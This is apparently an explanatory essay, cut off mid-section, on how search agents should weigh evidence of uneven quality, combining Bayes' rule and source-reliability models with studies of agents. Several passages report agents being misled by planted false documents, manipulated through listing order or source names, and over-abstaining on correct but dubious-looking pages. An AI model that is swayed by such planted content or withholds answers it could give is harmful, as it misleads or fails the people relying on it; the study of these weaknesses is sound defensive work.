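# How autonomous agents should weigh retrieved evidence of uneven quality before acting

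## What an agent must judge between searching and acting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Many agents also choose their own searches of the web or a collection of documents, then use what they find to write a report, order a product, change a file or advise a patient. Some of the pages they find report careful measurements, some copy other pages, and some are wrong. Search agents must therefore decide how far to believe this material and how much of it to gather before acting. Researchers in statistics, medicine and decision theory have long studied these questions, but agents now face them many times a day, often without a person watching.

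### The search-and-act loop

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the three tools a minimal search agent needs: search, fetch and stop. The agent receives a question and writes a query, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text. The agent can then fetch the full text of a page or write another query. It repeats this until it chooses to stop, then gives its answer and the evidence it has gathered. If the agent can act, the last step may be a payment instead of an answer. Each choice depends on the whole history so far, so a page found early can affect every later choice. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), even agents that write long reports from many sources increasingly share this architecture of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and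 synthesising.

Agents search often but read few documents in full. In *AgentIR*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran an open-weight research agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, on questions that take twenty or more searches to answer. With a standard retriever (the component that picks documents for a query), the agent made about 29 searches per question and opened about three full documents. The rest of its evidence came from search results, each of which showed at most the first 512 tokens of a document, or roughly 400 words. The documents average about 5,200 words and come from the fixed collection in *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025). An extract this short is often enough for finding a fact. For 86.5% of the questions, the answer appears within the first 512 tokens of at least one document. The extract is much less useful for judging a study, because the number of animals and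 how the laboratory assigned them to groups usually appear later in the document.

Logs from real use look similar. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to one research search service between June and December 2025. Nearly half of the sessions consisted of a single query. Among the longer ones, nine in ten had at most ten steps, and 89% of the gaps between steps lasted under a minute. Only 1.35% of sessions changed the number of results they requested. About a third of follow-up queries nearly repeated the previous query, and the documents returned by the two overlapped by 78% on average. The logs do not record whether the agents got their answers right, so they cannot show which of these habits do harm.

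### A foundation, a compound and eight pages

An invented case makes the problem concrete. All its numbers are made up, with an eye to easy arithmetic.

An agent manages the research budget of a charity focused on one disease. It must decide whether to fund a human trial of a compound. Its search returns eight pages, all containing the claim that the compound works in mice. Before the search, the agent put the probability of that claim at 10%. The charity would lose 1 unit if the trial failed and gain 9 if it succeeded.

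Eight pages that agree make a stronger case if eight laboratories tested the compound than if eight websites rewrote one press release, and the count alone doesn't show which happened. The set-up also has a gap, because the 10% concerns mice, while the gain and the loss depend on what happens in people.

### Belief as a number

The 10% is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly the agent should expect the claim to be true given what it knows. It is not a frequency, because the compound either works in mice or does not, and repeating the experiment will not make it work one time in ten. Two agents with different information can assign different probabilities to the same claim without either making a mistake.

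Bayes' rule gives the change in that number when evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9. The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With H for the claim and E for the evidence, the same rule is

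P(H|E) / P(not H|E) = (P(H) / P(not H)) × (P(E|H) / P(E|not H))

where P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. The derivation takes one step. The probability of H given E equals P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E), and the probability of not-H given E has the same form. Dividing the one by the other cancels P(E), the overall probability of seeing the evidence. An agent therefore never has to estimate how common such evidence is in general. It needs only the comparison between a world in which the claim is true and one in which it is false.

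Suppose an agent has to order a door seal for an old washing machine and estimates a 20% chance that a cheap seal will fit, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. It then finds a forum post whose writer reports that the seal fits. If such a post would turn up 60% of the time when the seal fits and 15% of the time when it does not, the likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. The posterior odds are 1/4 × 4 = 1, which is a probability of 50%. If the post instead came from a shop that writes the same sentence about every seal it sells, it would be equally likely whether or not the seal fits. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the agent should stay at 20%, however confident the wording.

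Multiplying is easy, but the agent must first estimate figures like the 60% and the 15%, or at least their ratio, and that is most of the work of weighing evidence. For the foundation's compound, the prior odds that it works in mice are 1 to 9, so the eight pages taken together would have to be nine times as probable if it works in mice as if it does not, just to bring the agent to even odds.

### Four judgments

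The agent must make four judgments to get from the eight pages to the grant. They are easy to treat as one, because a well-made page can seem to settle all four.

A single source is reliable to the extent that its reports depend on the truth. The shop that praises every seal is unreliable, even when it happens to be right. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that unreliable websites appear in search results often enough to matter, and *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) treats pages that look credible but mislead as a constant risk of research on the open web, even when nobody is attacking the agent. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in 2025, its early research agents consistently chose content farms (sites that mass-produce text to rank well in search engines) over more authoritative sources lower in the results, such as academic papers. Adding rules of thumb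 about source quality to the agents' instructions helped.

Two pages are independent sources for a claim if, once we know whether the claim is true, the content of one gives no further clue to the content of the other. An agent may multiply their likelihood ratios only if they are independent in this sense. A press release and a newspaper story based on it are not, even if both are accurate. An agent's own searches can also lead it to dependent sources. Ning and colleagues found that, on average, 54% of the new words in an agent's next query had already appeared in its earlier results, though they caution that this overlap does not prove the results caused the wording. Still, an agent that searches for an unusual phrase from its first page will tend to find other pages with that phrase, and some of those will be copies.

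The agent must also judge whether the finding applies to its case. A study has internal validity if its result is correct for the subjects and conditions it studied, and external validity if that result also holds in the case at hand. Eight excellent, independent laboratories could make it nearly certain that the compound works in mice and still leave the outcome of the human trial uncertain. Retrieving more pages about mice would not resolve that uncertainty. GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, therefore assesses this kind of mismatch separately from flaws in the studies themselves.

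Finally, the agent must judge whether the evidence is strong enough to act on, given the stakes. A belief that justifies a small, reversible step may be far too weak to justify a major one. In decision theory, the action threshold is the probability above which acting has a higher expected value than not acting.

Yu and colleagues had an AI judge label the errors in agents' step-by-step records, which gives some idea of how agents handle this last judgment. On one set of 100 search tasks, the judge found that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, stopped searching too early in 75, and the model answered 41% of the tasks correctly. MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight model, stopped too early in only one of the same tasks and got 73% right. Avoiding early stops was not enough on a harder set, where MiroThinker again seldom stopped early but wrote poor queries in 47 of 100 tasks and got 17% right, barely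 more than GPT-5-mini's 15%.

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, looked directly at the evidence an agent held when it answered. They called evidence good if it was both clear and sufficient to answer the question. A base model answered without ever reaching good evidence in 63% of its runs. Agents trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success, did so in 35%. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered on good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without supporting evidence. These were small models of 7 billion parameters, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. Both studies also used factual questions on which a wrong answer had no consequences. Evidence that is sufficient to answer such a question may be far from sufficient to justify paying for a trial.

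All four judgments assume that the agent has understood the page it read, which is not a safe assumption either. *Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 review of medical uses by Wong, Ong and colleagues, cites a test by Keplinger and colleagues in which OpenAI's Deep Research wrote a dermatology literature review. More than half of the statements for which the agent cited a source contained at least one subtle inaccuracy or misrepresentation of that source.

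### How an agent's position differs from a reader's

A careful reader faces the same four judgments and has no more control over the search engine's ranking than an agent does. The differences are partly of degree, because an agent's conclusions can depend heavily on the ranking. In the *AgentIR* experiments, the same agent answered the same questions from the same collection of about 100,000 documents, and only the retriever changed. The agent got 34% right with BM25, a classic method that matches words, and 51% with a modern retriever that compares meanings. With a retriever that also took in the agent's written reasoning, it got 66% right. The effect also appears with a stronger agent. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, the same change from BM25 to the modern retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%.

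Order can also influence the action itself. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that shopping agents built on different models all favoured the top row of a product page, and that small changes to a product's description could substantially increase its seller's market share. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found only modest effects of position in search results, but a severe preference for whichever business made the first offer. Even in the least lopsided case, GPT-4.1 took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. The two studies differ on how much list position matters, and newer models may behave better. But sellers, or anyone seeking a foundation's money, can exploit such habits if they know about them.

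A reader's mistake usually has to pass through a decision by that reader or somebody else before it does any damage, whereas an agent may act first. Anthropic estimated in early 2026 that 73% of the tool calls made through its public interface had a human involved in some way, and that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. Those averages are reassuring, but Anthropic's own model did the classifying, and nearly half of the calls concerned software engineering. Human approval of each action is also becoming less common. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated check now replaces it by default on several plans of Anthropic's coding agent. Such a check screens actions for danger but does not test whether the evidence behind a harmless-looking action is sound.

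Agents run in many copies, and Wong and colleagues warn that uncritical use could amplify errors at scale. Copies of one agent with the same search tool will tend to find the same pages and misjudge them in the same way, whereas human readers tend to misjudge a source in different ways. If twenty foundations used the agent in the example, all twenty might fund the compound on the strength of the same eight pages, and to an outsider the grants would look like twenty separate opinions in its favour.

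## How far to believe a source that may be wrong

One of the foundation's eight pages might be a news item on a university's website announcing that the compound works in mice. How far that page alone should move the agent from 10% depends on the source's reliability, or how closely its reports follow the truth.

### Source, study and claim

An agent that gives a website a high rating for accurate reporting still has to judge the quality of the studies it reports. The university's page can faithfully report a laboratory's result even if the experiment was too small to show anything, and a careless page can garble the result of an excellent experiment. Suppose the experiment gets the right answer about the compound with probability 0.8, and the page reports the result correctly with probability 0.75. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the probability that both the experiment and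 the report are right is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

A claim's plausibility does not depend on who makes it. In Bayes' rule, plausibility is the prior, here 10%, and the source's reliability goes into the likelihood ratio. An agent that starts from a low prior and also rates the source as less reliable because the claim is unlikely counts the same doubt twice.

Intelligence services grade a source separately from the information it provides. The Admiralty code, used by NATO forces, gives each report a letter for the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number for the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the source or the information cannot be judged. A B4 report is a doubtful claim from a usually reliable source, and an E1 report is a confirmed claim from an unreliable one. The code has no rule for combining the two grades,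 so someone with a B4 report still has to decide whether to believe it. The number also combines the claim's plausibility with corroboration from other sources, which are separate inputs in Bayes' rule.

Courts face the same problem with witnesses. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019) represents testimony as a network with one variable for whether the event happened and another for whether the witness is credible. Testimony from a credible witness raises the court's belief in the event, while testimony from a discredited one has little or no effect. Discrediting a witness is therefore not evidence that the testimony is false. Agents and people can both make the mistake of treating a claim as false because it appears on a disreputable website.

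### A model of the unreliable source

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, put numbers on this. They had scientific instruments in mind, but the model fits a web page equally well. The user does not know whether the instrument is reliable. With probability r it is, and then it says yes if the claim is true and no if it is false. Otherwise it is a randomizer, which says yes with probability a whatever the truth is. If the source reports directly on the claim, then

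P(yes | true) = r + (1 − r)a

P(yes | false) = (1 − r)a

Dividing the first by the second gives

likelihood ratio = 1 + r / ((1 − r)a)

With r at 0.6, as in the chain above, and a at 0.5, a yes has probability 0.8 if the compound works and 0.2 if it does not, so the ratio is 4. The agent's prior odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, and one report raises the probability of "works in mice" from 10% to 31%. The result is quite different for other values of r and a.

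| r | a | Likelihood ratio | "Works in mice" after one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.5 | 22% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 16 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 19 | 68% |

A source with an r of only 0.6 is nearly as useful as one with an r of 0.9 if it seldom announces a success without cause, but readers tend to think about r and forget a. An agent can roughly estimate a from what else the source publishes. For example, a university news page that announces a breakthrough every week and has never announced a failure has an a close to 1.

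The report should also change how much the agent trusts the source. A reliable source reports yes only when the claim is true, which had a prior probability of 10%, while a randomizer reports yes half the time. The agent should therefore multiply the odds that the source is reliable by 0.1/0.5, which lowers them from 3:2 to 3:10 and lowers trust from 60% to 23%. In general, a yes raises trust in its source only if the claim's prior probability was higher than a, the randomizer's probability of reporting yes. So the same page should make the agent more confident in the compound but less confident in the page. This doesn't count the evidence twice, because both results come from one calculation.

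Bovens and Hartmann also consider reports on a consequence of the hypothesis rather than on the hypothesis itself. In their worked case, the prior, r and a are all one half, and the consequence holds three times in four if the hypothesis is true and one time in four if it is false. A positive report on the consequence raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 62.5%, while a positive report on the hypothesis itself would raise it to 75%. Similarly, a page saying that the compound lowered some marker in the blood is weaker evidence for a claim about the disease than a page reporting on the disease itself.

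The main criticism of the model is that few sources are always right or purely random. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines a partly reliable source as one that does better than chance but doesn't always tell the truth. An article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science objects to treating an unreliable source's answers as unrelated to the truth. Its model has one kind of source that makes only random errors and another that leans towards yes but still responds somewhat to the truth. Suppose the first kind says yes 90% of the time when a claim is true and 10% when it is false, and the second 95% and 70%. If an agent thinks its source has a 0.6 probability of being the first kind, a yes has a likelihood ratio of 2.7 and raises the agent's belief in the claim to 23%, against 31% in the simpler model. The difference is modest, and an agent's guess at that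 probability will usually introduce a larger error than the choice of model.

### Three awkward cases

A reliable source can make a very improbable claim believable. Suppose a newspaper that prints the right lottery number 95% of the time (r = 0.95) reports the winner of a lottery with ten million tickets. Before the draw, that number had a one in ten million chance of winning. But the paper was also very unlikely to print it by mistake. The paper makes an error 5% of the time, and an error could produce any of the other numbers, so its chance of printing this one when another had won (a) is about one in 200 million. The likelihood ratio, r/a, is therefore about 190 million, and the report is 95% likely to be true.

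Suppose the same newspaper reports that a compound cures every cancer in mice, a claim with a prior of 1 in 10,000. A careless newspaper is quite likely to print that story, because cures attract readers. If that likelihood, *a*, is 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 96 and the claim's probability rises to only about 1%. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) derive a similar result for questions with many possible answers. The weight of a report depends on how often the source is right and on how likely it is to give this particular answer when it is wrong, so a single trust score per source isn't enough. An agent should be suspicious of a surprising claim mainly where somebody had a reason, or an easy way, to make that mistake.

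When a good journal retracts a paper, the agent should give the retraction more weight than the journal's reputation, which was only a proxy for how carefully someone had checked the paper. If the authors invented the data, the paper would have looked the same whether or not the compound works, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent should return to its prior of 10%. It should not go below 10%, since invented data are no evidence of failure either. Other retractions need different treatment. A coding error that reversed the result may turn the paper into evidence against the claim, whereas a journal may withdraw a duplicate publication whose data are sound. An agent may also miss a retraction. *The Lancet* retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on the MMR vaccine and autism in 2010, but a copy saved before then carries no notice, and neither do the pages that cited it earlier. An agent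 that relies on a paper therefore has to look up its current status separately.

The third case is a poor source with no motive to mislead. A forum member who writes that a washing-machine seal fits, because it looked about right in the shop, is sincere, but the claim is nearly useless as evidence because the member doesn't know whether the seal fits. A source with a motive to mislead can still be informative, because the motive affects its positive and negative reports differently. Suppose the compound's manufacturer has r at 0.3 and otherwise claims success 95% of the time. Its announcement of success has a likelihood ratio of only 1.45, but its announcement of failure is nearly ten times as probable if the compound fails as if it works. A rule that blocks interested parties would discard their reports of failure, which are the most informative reports they can make.

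### Reputation as a short cut

All this assumes that the agent has some idea of r. It can rarely check a source's past reports, so it relies on reputation, as people do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research by Metzger and Flanagin on why people use rules of thumb about credibility when evaluating a source properly would take too much effort. Relying on reputation is reasonable because it sums up many past checks by other people, and a publisher with a good reputation has a reason to be careful. An agent that sees only the first few hundred words of most documents also has little else to judge them by.

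The objection to relying on reputation is that it ignores content. It gives the same weight to everything a publisher prints, including papers later retracted, and almost none to a careful analysis by an unknown author. Reputation can also be too coarse a measure of which sources are suitable. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) gives the example of a question about how often one can take ibuprofen. A city health commission and a practising physician are both suitable sources, but a scheme that grades sources by category may rank the physician lower. The paper also warns that well-presented errors will get through unless the system checks the claims themselves.

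Defenders of the short cut can answer that reputation should only set the starting value of r. That value should vary with the subject, and reputation should matter less as the agent reads more, so the journal's name should add little once the agent has examined a study's methods. For important claims, the agent can also leave the page to see what independent sources have found, which fact-checkers call lateral reading. This seems like the right way to use reputation, but it defends actual agents only if their choices stop depending on the source's name once they can read the content.

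### How agents respond to a source's name

Two studies from 2026 presented the same material under different names. One of them, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026), gave 12 models from six providers pairs of news stories, papers or products with equivalent content but different sources. The models, which included GPT-4.1-Mini, were mostly small and are now old. Some of their preferences were sensible. When asked to recommend papers for a seminar, they chose the one labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health and 19% of the time when it was computer vision. The weight they gave the journal's reputation therefore depended on the subject, as people who defend relying on reputation would want.

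Other preferences depended on how the source's name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its X handle, which suggests that an impostor using the full name might be preferred to the real organisation using its handle. Khan and colleagues then used real coverage of 3,855 events, with one article per event from each of a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which ones the models selected. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

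In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) excluded the effect of real reputations by using invented sources. They attributed 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible facts about fictional people, places and products to these sources. They measured how far the attribution changed the probability of each answer in 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. Eleven of the 13 preferred information from both government agencies and newspapers to information from private individuals and social media users. The models' source rankings agreed fairly closely, at 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Repeating the less trusted source's claim was enough to reverse the preference.

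When no source was named, nothing in these tests favoured either answer, and "Can't be answered" was the right choice whenever the models had it. Seven of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 3%. Asking a model which source it finds more credible is also not a safe guide to its behaviour. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference and the behaviour were significant in opposite directions. Schuster and colleagues do not claim that it is correct to rank governments above newspapers and newspapers above individuals, since institutions can be captured and an individual may know more.

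Neither study shows what happens when the better-known source has the worse content. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Source Preference in the Wild* with 12 newer and older agents, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which searched the live web on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and papers. To isolate the effect of the source, they compared items that met the same requirements and rotated each list of results so that every item appeared once in every position. Every model favoured some sites and avoided others, and the models largely agreed on which.

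Song and colleagues then compared pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a disfavoured site, agents that picked only one of the two took the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). They took it 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% when both sites were neutral. Reputation therefore did much more than break ties between equally good items. The preference may be partly reasonable, because a site's name may carry real information about delivery or refunds that the listing leaves out. But when the researchers swapped the names on equally good items without changing the text, GPT-5.6-Luna still chose a product 27 percentage points more often under the preferred name.

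Missing information accounts for part of this. Agents sometimes justified a choice by saying that the preferred shop is usually cheap, when neither listing gave a price. Adding the same price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested, by between 3 and 28 points. Defenders of reputation predict this drop, but it was small for Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, which went from choosing the preferred shop 96% of the time to about 94%.

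The same study shows how such a habit can arise. The researchers trained three small models to choose the better of two products, and put an invented shop's name on the better product in 80% of the training pairs. Afterwards the models chose that shop 70 to 75% of the time even when the two products were equally good. When the name was on the better product in only half the training pairs, the models chose the shop about 50% of the time. A model can learn to use reputation as a short cut from accurate examples, and keep using it where it is no longer informative.

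### How agents respond to signs of unreliability

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested how agents respond to pages that look dubious. It replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query. The experimenters separately controlled whether the source looked trustworthy, whether the document was relevant, and whether its claims were correct. They gave documents meant to look untrustworthy a web domain from a list of fake and misleading sites and a style to match. They set each of the three properties at 0%, 50% or 100% of documents while keeping the other two at 100%, which made seven conditions. Twelve systems answered 200 questions from each of two collections in every condition, for a total of 33,600 runs.

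Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to search, answered 78 to 80% of the questions correctly however dubious its sources looked. Three other open-weight agents also changed little or not at all. The systems based on GPT-5 changed more. When every source looked untrustworthy, GPT-5-mini on its low reasoning setting declined to answer 22.5% of the time, up from 14%. On its high setting, it kept searching and used all 100 of its allowed searches in 62.7% of runs, up from 32%. All the systems still gave definite answers in many runs.

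In these runs, the dubious-looking pages were correct. Search-R1 ignored the warning signs and got most answers right, while GPT-5-mini on its high setting was right in at most 37% of runs. Ignoring such signs is harmful when the documents really are bad. With only irrelevant documents, Search-R1's share of confident wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%, whereas the GPT-5 systems mostly abstained or ran out of searches. False but relevant documents were harder to resist than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR, a small agent for scientific literature, declined to answer 38% of the time when everything it found was irrelevant, but only 15.2% when everything was false.

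Rousseau and colleagues also propose a score that rewards caution. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Abstaining, or running out of searches, earns 1 minus the product of the shares of trustworthy, relevant and correct documents, which comes to 1 if any share is 0% and 0 if all three are 100%. Averaged over the three conditions in which one property was at 0%, GPT-5-mini on its high setting got 27% of answers right but scored 0.96, while Search-R1 got 35% right and scored 0.37. Which of the two is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, which the score fixes by assumption. The models are also small, and a real search returns several documents at once, some of which might contradict the bad one.

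False pages that look respectable are a subtler danger. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026) tested their effect by planting false documents among the sources available to research agents on 100 tasks. It paired each of two open-source research frameworks with three models, and counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. On average, a single planted document misled 54.7% of reports, compared with none when no document was planted.

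Reports adopted false conclusions more often when the source claimed more authority. With three planted documents per task, the rate was 61% when the documents claimed to come from a high-authority institution, 57.7% for a medium-authority one and 46.2% for a low-authority one. Google's Gemini Deep Research was more sensitive to authority, with rates of 54%, 46% and 8%. In the open-source systems, format mattered even more than the institution's standing. The same false conclusion was adopted 61% of the time when formatted as a scientific paper and 37.5% of the time as a social media post. Anyone can imitate a paper's layout, so it is a poor sign of reliability.

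A false document's rank made little difference once it was among the ten search results. False documents misled the agent in 66.2% of reports when they were at the front of the results and 64.5% when they were at the back. This fits with the earlier finding that a better retriever greatly improves an agent's accuracy, because the retriever determines which documents reach the agent at all. Timing mattered far more than rank. A false document introduced just before the agent wrote its report misled it 85.5% of the time, against 40.5% for one present from the start, apparently because later searches can displace an early error.

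The open-source agents were often misled by pages that a direct check would have caught. When asked to check the planted documents, five models with search tools had each classified every one as misleading, and the three models behind the agents were among those five or closely related to them. Instructing the agents to verify evidence as they went reduced how often they were misled from 60–76% to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to 20–58%, but using both defences did not reliably improve on using one.

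### Recognising a better source and using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, directly measured this gap between recognising the better record and using it. They tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Sol, the newest model in any of these studies. In the experiment, two sources contradict each other about a fact. One has been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. They asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which version it supported. They then swapped the two records, kept everything else the same, and measured how far the model's choices moved. A movement of 100 points means the choice always followed the better record.

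| Model | Identifies the better record | Movement when the records change places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Zhang and colleagues do not call any of these choices correct, because the dispute stays unresolved. If the records are a fair guide, the first source's report has a likelihood ratio of 7 and the second's has a ratio of 1, so under Bayes' rule an agent with no other information should side with the first. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol used the records correctly, while Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source but did not use that information. The difference may not reflect progress over time, since the models differ in much besides age and the scenarios are artificial.

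Better instructions can narrow the gap in some models. Restating the relevant facts in the prompt raised the effect of the records from 1 to 26 points in one 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 5 to 14 in another. Adding an explicit rule for weighing evidence raised both to about 65. In a smaller Qwen model the effect stayed near zero, although the rule did make that model more sensitive to whether reports rested on separate original evidence. The rule may have worked better than Khan and colleagues' failed instruction because it told models what to do with a given piece of evidence, whereas theirs told models to disregard a preference.

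Agents sometimes lack a source's track record and have only a statement about it. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions, then asked again with a sentence saying that some source had chosen a particular wrong option. On questions they had first answered correctly, the models switched to that wrong option 41.1% of the time when the source was "a subject expert" and 12.5% when it was "most people". The models answered without extended reasoning, which probably made them easier to sway.

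In another version the sentence said that the source was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma 4 switched in 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of cases respectively, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3%. GPT-5.4 switched in 7 to 10% of cases whatever the stated accuracy, and Qwen3-32B in 25 to 29%. GPT-5.4's steadiness may not be desirable. On a question with ten options, as many of these have, a source that is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly multiplies the odds between its chosen option and any other by 9 × 9 = 81. A model would have to be very sure of its first answer to keep it, and these models initially answered only about half the questions correctly. Because the models did not know, as the experimenters did, that the source's option was wrong, Ravikiran and Vohra say that their figures do not establish that the models deferred too much.

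Training a model to stick to its answers can make this worse. According to *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026), the usual training against sycophancy (giving in to whatever the user says) never shows the model whether a source is reliable, so it only makes the model more or less willing to believe any source. As Yang and Yeung increased this willingness in a 7-billion-parameter model, its acceptance of a reliable source rose from 0 to 97%, and its rejection of a worthless one fell from 85% to 0.

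With two possible answers, the correct rule is to change your answer if the source is more likely to be right than you are. Training the model on examples that stated the source's reliability raised its share of right decisions from 64% to 84%. But the model relied on the reliability the source claimed for itself, not on a separately audited record, so a source could persuade it just by claiming to be accurate.

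A model may use an answer even after checking it and finding it wrong. Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on 12 models, measuring checking and use in separate trials on the same items. On one set of logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to judge it still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time when it was presented as outside evidence. Developers who ask an agent to rate its sources therefore also need to test whether a bad rating changes what the agent does.

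### Estimating reliability by cross-checking

Most websites have no record of past accuracy. RA-RAG, a method that Hwang and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to estimate each source's reliability by comparing its answers with those of other sources, so no one has to supply the correct answers. The system puts the same set of questions to each source separately and takes a vote among the answers. It gives more weight to sources that agree with the result and less to those that disagree, then repeats the vote with the new weights until the weights settle. When a user later asks a question, the system takes a weighted vote among a few sources that are both relevant and highly weighted.

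Later work examines the whole search as well as the final vote. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trains a model to judge whether an agent attributed conflicting evidence correctly, resolved the conflict properly and considered whether its sources were independent. It uses a six-layer decision tree, and the trained judge reached 83.9% exact accuracy on a test set of 1,160 checked search records. Such a judge could reward agents during training for handling sources well, whereas most current training rewards only the final answer.

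Checking whether sources are independent fixes a weakness in simple cross-checking. A vote can identify good sources if they tend to agree because they are right, while bad sources make different mistakes. But if five websites copy the same mistaken press release, they also agree, and a system like RA-RAG would give them more weight and give less to the one laboratory that did the experiment properly.

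## When several sources count as one

All eight pages in the foundation's search agree that the compound works in mice. Suppose each page, read alone, has a likelihood ratio of 4, like the source with an r of 0.6 in the earlier model. Their combined likelihood ratio depends on how they came to agree.

### Independence given the truth

Independent reports, as defined earlier, give no further clue to each other once the truth of the claim is known. With R1 and R2 for two reports and H for the claim, this means that

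P(R1 and R2 | H) = P(R1 | H) × P(R2 | H)

P(R1 and R2 | not H) = P(R1 | not H) × P(R2 | not H)

Statisticians call two reports conditionally independent when their errors are unrelated. Such reports can still agree nearly all the time. Two good thermometers in one room, for example, almost always agree because both respond to the same temperature. A shared mistake, such as the same misspelt name on two pages, is therefore much better evidence of copying than agreement, which is poor evidence of it.

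If the eight reports are conditionally independent, their combined ratio is 4 to the 8th power, or 65,536, which turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into about 7,300 to 1. The compound then almost certainly works in mice.

The calculation changes if some pages copied others. An evidence root is the original observation, study or document to which one or more pages trace back, and an echo is a page that repeats a claim without adding a root of its own. The general rule for two reports, dependent or not, is

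ratio for both = ratio for R1 × P(R2 | R1, H) / P(R2 | R1, not H)

A website that reprints every press release would have printed this one whether or not the compound works, so the last fraction is 1 and the reprint adds no evidence. After eight such reprints of one report, the agent's estimate is still 31%, the same as after the report alone.

| Separate roots behind the eight pages | Combined ratio | "Works in mice" |
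|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 31% |
| 2 | 16 | 64% |
| 3 | 64 | 88% |
| 4 | 256 | 97% |
| 8 | 65,536 | over 99.9% |

Most of the gain from adding sources comes from the first few independent ones, so an agent that has found one should value a second far more than another ten pages that draw on the first.

Some repetitions of a claim add a little information, because whoever repeats it may check it first. If a newspaper consults outside experts and so prints 90% of true press releases but only 60% of false ones, its story adds a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to the evidence from the release. That raises the agent's confidence in the claim from 31% to 40%.

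*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) turns root-counting into a rule that software can apply. Two claims count as independent only if each traces back to at least one acceptable root and they share no root. Pages with no traceable root therefore fail the test, however different they look. Tracing can be hard. *LaunderBench* (2026) points out that "X told me" may describe a report from someone who established the fact or someone who only heard it, so the agent has to find out where X got it. Citations can also be circular, with two pages citing each other.

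Even perfect tracing would not prove that sources are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) notes that two datasets can sample the same population, two sensors can pick up the same interference, and two documents can depend on a common source that neither records. People who want to appear independent can also hide where their material came from.

### Partial dependence

Many sources fall between full independence and copying. A simple formula gives a rough idea of what they are worth. Suppose n laboratories each estimate the size of the compound's effect, every estimate has the same error variance s², and the errors of any two laboratories have correlation c. The variance of the average is then s²(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. The average of m fully independent estimates would have a variance of s²/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

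m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

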